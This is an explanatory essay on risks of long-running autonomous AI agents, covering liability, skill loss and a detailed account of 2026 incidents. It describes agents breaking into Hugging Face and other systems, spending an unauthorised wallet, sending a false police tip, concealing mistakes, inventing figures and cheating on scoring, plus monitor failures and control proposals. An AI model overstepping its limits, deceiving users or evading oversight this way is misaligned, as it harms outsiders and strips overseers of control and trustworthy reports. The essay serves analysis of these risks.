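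Recent data still show that the companies that make agents use them far more than everyone else does. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share was 63.3% at subscribing organisations and 16.5% among individual users. Agents generate far more text than chatbots, so these shares overstate how much of the work goes to agents. But the gap supports the argument that access alone does not lead people to make full use of a tool. OpenAI's staff had no usage limits and shared a lot of advice about what the agents could do.

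DeepMind's October report describes a company full of experts, with AI writing most of its code, that still saw no significant speed-up. This fits both the claim that organisations adapt slowly and, equally well, the speed-up formula, in which the work that people still do sets the pace. The rapid rise in Anthropic's 26% figure suggests that "decades" may be too long an estimate for companies that build AI. Hospitals and payroll departments, where mistakes harm people outside the company, could well take much longer.

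### Who answers for an agent's work

Naming a lead agent can improve a team's work, but an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. If the new payroll program underpays 400 people, somebody else has to take responsibility. Shahidi and colleagues describe the main legal choice as between negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a person pays for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care. That person could be the engineer who delegated the decision or a colleague who relied on the result. Under strict liability, the company that developed or deployed the agent pays even if it took reasonable care.

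Liability for negligence gives people a reason to supervise agents, but long runs make "reasonable care" hard to define. An engineer who reads all the code carefully may still miss most of its hidden defects, as programmers did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A standard that requires more than people can do assigns blame without improving supervision. Strict liability encourages developers to make safer agents, but a developer can't see that a customer gave an agent access to a live salary database. Strict liability may also lead developers to withhold useful products.

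The European Union has moved some way towards strict liability. Shahidi and colleagues consider its 2024 product liability directive the most advanced attempt so far, because it explicitly covers software and later updates. Covering updates matters for agents because their behaviour can change after the customer has bought them.

The experiments with teams tested only agents, but they suggest that one person in a company should answer for the result of a whole run, with the authority to stop it and enough time to check it. An engineer who is nominally responsible for 40 runs a day has 12 minutes for each. Human review becomes selective at scale. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent work a week for further examination, and people look at roughly the 50 most serious, or one in 2,000.

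### How beginners learn

A junior engineer learns payroll software partly by writing small modules and correcting the mistakes. If agents write those modules, the company saves money now but may later lack people who can check the agents. The problem is worse if checking requires skills that people acquire only by doing the work.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill helped people find hidden defects, but experience with agents didn't measurably help. Years of directing agents may therefore not prepare people to find these defects as well as years of programming would.

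In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly by having 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, with some randomly assigned to use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The study covered one short session with a chatbot, and an agent that works overnight leaves a beginner even less to do. Nobody has yet measured how that affects learning over several years.

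Beginners also learn by asking colleagues, and agents may replace some of those conversations. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels. They probably got answers faster from agents. But a beginner who asks an agent why an experiment crashed misses whatever else an expert would have mentioned, and experts don't learn what beginners find confusing.

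A company can treat junior work as training and pay for it even when an agent would be cheaper. Suppose it needs 20 experienced engineers, each of whom stays ten years, and a beginner takes five years to become experienced. Two engineers leave each year, so the company must keep ten beginners in training, or more if some drop out. Each company would save money by hiring engineers that others had trained, but if every company did this, there would soon be no newly trained engineers to hire.

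## What risks grow when agents work unattended

If an agent ports the payroll program badly, the company using the agent suffers most of the harm. But an agent with a command line and an internet connection can also harm people who never used it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and sometimes nobody found out for months.

### Why longer runs carry more risk

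The longer an agent works unattended, the more actions it takes between checks. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the longest unsupervised stretches of work were getting longer. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one action in 10,000 goes seriously beyond what the engineer allowed. Over the 900 steps of the payroll port, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 9%. Checking more often doesn't change that chance, but it limits how much the agent does after it oversteps. If the engineer looks only at the end, the agent takes 450 more steps on average. If the engineer looks every 50 steps, it takes about 25.

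Errors also go unnoticed for longer, and the damage can grow in the meantime. Long delays are well documented in the 2026 incidents, though a lack of monitoring caused the delays at least as much as long runs did.

An agent also gathers access as it works. In the payroll port, it might find the password for the live salary database at nine o'clock, when it has no use for the password, and use it at two in the morning because a test needs real salaries. OpenAI's agents accumulated access in this way over several weeks. It is an inference that ordinary office work leads to the same thing.

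A long run gives an agent more chances to meet an obstacle it can't get past within the limits it was given. It can then stop or go around those limits to finish, and agents have repeatedly gone around them. It is less certain whether length itself adds to the pressure to go around limits, because hard tasks cause both long runs and obstacles.

These factors may multiply. If expected harm is proportional to the number of actions, the time until discovery and the amount of access, doubling all three makes it eight times as large. Nobody has measured whether harm grows this way. The same arithmetic implies that an agent with almost no access can do little harm to outsiders, even in a ten-day run.

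### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case so far, in which all four factors were present. In May 2026, OpenAI was training new research models in sandboxes. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, one of them left a note in an internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and by late June they had administrator access to it.

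An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a security problem with the same service in July didn't know how significant the activity was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. They also restarted the company's cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

The evaluation required agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that got stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. From 10 July they used one another's discoveries to run commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and internal credentials. They also broke into four other services, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

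Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, 69 days after the first note. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

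### Other incidents of 2026

Most of the other published incidents did less harm, but people often took longer to find out about them:

| What the agent did | When | Harm | When people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | Unauthorised access | August, about seven months later |
| An OpenAI model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | 26 June | An unauthorised payment | September, at least 67 days later |
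| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian portal for Medicare statistics | June or 18 July | Access to non-public files, but no personal information | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least 54 days later |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | 18 July | A false lead in a real case | Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later |

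ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 July, citing the prime minister, whereas Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, puts it in June. Australia's deputy prime minister said the information wasn't particularly sensitive and compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence. The government objected more strongly to the delay and to OpenAI sending the notice to a department's general email address. It is investigating whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies didn't notice the breach.

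The cryptocurrency payment is one of 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them occurred in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In the payment case and one other, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was permitted or ethical, but the model went ahead. In the payment case, it concluded that the money in the wallet was "effectively abandoned".

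Some published cases involve deception. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found many notes in which the model told its future self to conceal mistakes, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Another model invented earnings figures for a California county after failing to find the real ones.

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number of notices is little indication of the harm done to each organisation.

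On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and exceeded the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

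Two measurements of how often agents seriously overreach give very different rates. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems, or one per 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had told the agent to attack a simulated network, given it internet access and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Most of the 481 million records come from much less dangerous setups, so the two rates can't be averaged, and neither is a good estimate for an agent porting a payroll system overnight.

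The long delays were largely avoidable. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. None of the agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, METR can count only incidents that somebody has found. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the most worrying one because it accepted Claude's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

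### Persistence, poor limits or the wrong goal?

Agents may overstep because they persist too long, because people set their limits badly, or because they pursue goals that conflict with the user's. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

OpenAI's data are strong evidence of persistence. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Most agents had already cheated to get the answer they were supposed to find, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which had no effect on their scores.

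Badly set limits explain other incidents better. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner had left it on by mistake. The instructions also didn't say which systems the agent could attack. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. When Anthropic re-ran parts of this incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

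The false police tip also began with a poor assignment. Claude's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page for reporting information about murders, the obvious task is to submit a tip.

Limits explain the behavior of Claude Mythos 5 less well. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, the model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. It then used its access to one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

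Models may learn such recklessness in training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program fails to detect a successful cheat, it rewards the model and makes the next cheat more likely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than it had before this training. This is good evidence that rewarding cheats can produce reckless behaviour. It doesn't prove that such rewards caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic doesn't consider them the only cause.

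Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that getting around instructions in order to complete a task is itself a fundamental failure of alignment. That seems right, because an agent that puts finishing the task above the user's restrictions doesn't share the user's priorities, even if its aim is innocent. It still matters whether the agent has any goals beyond the task, because those goals wouldn't disappear when the task ended or when somebody gave it permission to stop.

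Anthropic found no such goals and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. But in OpenAI's evidence, some agents on the message board stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access for the group. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another wrote "GO". These agents seem to have picked up new goals from one another during the run, a more abrupt change than the goal drift in the trading simulation.

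Researchers could separate the explanations by re-running the same recorded incidents with one change at a time:

| Change | If persistence is the cause | If poor limits are the cause | If the agent has goals beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent report failure without penalty | Much less overstepping | Little change | Little change |
| State exactly what is off limits | Some overstepping continues | Much less overstepping | Some overstepping continues |
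| Tell the agent that the task is complete | It stops | It stops | It may continue |
| Make the agent believe nobody is monitoring it | Little change | Little change | More overstepping |

Asking the model or reading its reasoning isn't enough to establish what it believed. In July, Anthropic concluded from Claude's written reasoning that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. The company withdrew that conclusion in September after re-running the incidents with altered evidence.

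The re-runs so far suggest that no single explanation fits every incident. Clearer limits would probably have prevented Opus 4.7's attack and the police tip, but they might not have stopped Mythos 5 or the OpenAI agents that wouldn't give up. Deployment also matters. When OpenAI tested its models with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

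### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, argues that the risk to people rises as they give up more control. The most autonomous agent on its scale can write and run new code without human control. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in going that far, and many foreseeable harms. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 17 months after the paper was published.

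The incident supports their claim that risk grows with autonomy, but not necessarily their conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, think people can control AI with methods engineers already use for other dangerous systems. These include giving a program only the access it needs, keeping independent backups, and adding automatic cut-offs that work even when the program fails. For example, a payroll agent with no access to the live database can't corrupt it, whatever the agent decides to do. On this view, an agent can work without constant approval if the system around it limits the damage.

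The Hugging Face incident can be read as support for either view. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented it or caught it early, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI knows more about its agents than nearly any of its customers do, and it still hadn't applied its own monitoring to these evaluations, so a small company can't be expected to do better by itself.

People also fail at this work. Engineers delete databases, clerks mistype salaries, and some employees steal. The fair comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the job, and if an agent makes fewer serious mistakes, refusing to use it also causes harm. But copies of a model can make the same mistake at a thousand companies on the same night, whereas a tired engineer's mistakes are limited to one company.

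### Gradual disempowerment

Agents could also weaken human control without breaking any rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions lose a reason to consider people's interests. Competition makes this shift hard to resist, since a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

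People's loss of influence could reinforce itself. Firms that depend less on workers could use their wealth to shape laws, and a state that depends less on workers' taxes would have less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become irreversible, even if every agent did exactly what its user asked.

A good reply is that people's influence doesn't depend only on their work. Pensioners contribute little labour but have considerable political power because they vote. People who still own property, vote and control the courts could tax automated firms and set limits on them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's work to shift towards controlling AI, which would keep people in important positions.

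Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and no society has yet tested whether voting rights last without that dependence. The argument is therefore a chain of plausible inferences about a situation that doesn't exist. It would gain support if governments became less responsive to ordinary voters as a larger share of government revenue came from automated firms.

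### Power without the consent of staff

A company director who wants to break the law usually needs employees to help. Any of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Suppose a scheme needs 200 employees, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. If four people can carry out the same scheme by directing agents, the chance falls to 8%.

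*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to governments. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a small group with enough capable and obedient AI systems might not, especially if nobody else had systems as good.

Developers can train agents to refuse illegal orders, and agents leave much fuller records than conspirators do. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, and one acted to stop a transfer of private data. But their refusals didn't stop the other agents, and whoever controls a model's training can make it more obedient. A group that wants to misuse agents also has to get past customers, courts and the police, who can't stop the agents by withholding consent but can still punish the people who direct them.

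A practical safeguard would be to require several people to approve any change to what the agents may do, and to send the records to someone outside the group. The 200 employees used to provide such a check, though nobody had designed it.

### Proposals for long autonomous work

The simplest proposal is to report incidents. OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep cases private. It created the framework after outside researchers exposed about 17,000 posts by its agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI says it wants to develop common standards with other companies and regulators, and Anthropic is setting up its own regular reporting process. Publishing every detail of a breach may help other attackers. Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations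 for that reason and because they asked it to. A deadline for telling the victim avoids most of this problem and would have addressed Australia's main complaint.

Limits on access also have broad support. ASD (2026), Australia's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, advises organisations to isolate agents and give them more autonomy only as evidence builds that they are safe. Anthropic asks the organisations that test its models without cybersecurity safeguards to confirm that each task has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions. It prefers "You should not access the internet" to "you do not have internet access" because the instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection on by mistake, when the statement would be false.

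Limits on a run's duration are harder to justify. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have cut them short. It would also have prevented most of the impressive demonstrations of long work, or forced people to keep restarting them. And it might not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents left notes that others could continue from. Limiting what an agent may do before someone reviews its work would address the risk more directly. OpenAI now limits its staff's response time instead. If the most severe kind of alert goes off, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

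Outside assessors can check whether a company follows its own rules. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident independently. Anthropic has given METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks to study the Claude incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that no company can solve AI safety "working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a company can refuse such access unless a law requires it. Assessors also need their own safeguards, since Claude attacked outsiders during tests that the UK institute and Anthropic's evaluation partner had set up.

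The most disputed proposal is to slow down the automation of AI research itself. If agents help build stronger agents, each new model may arrive before people have found the faults in the last one. Anthropic supports a coordinated way to pace this work that outsiders can verify. Mowshowitz reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I think it is a good time to slow down". But OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach comparable abilities soon, so a pause at one company would gain only a little time.

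In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies and the government to be able to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

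The companies' interests are a good reason to examine the details, but they don't show that a waiting period is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more substantial objection that restricting who may develop powerful AI leaves the technology with a few companies, which makes society more dependent on their judgement and more vulnerable if one of them fails. A waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would concentrate the technology less than a licence that every developer needed.
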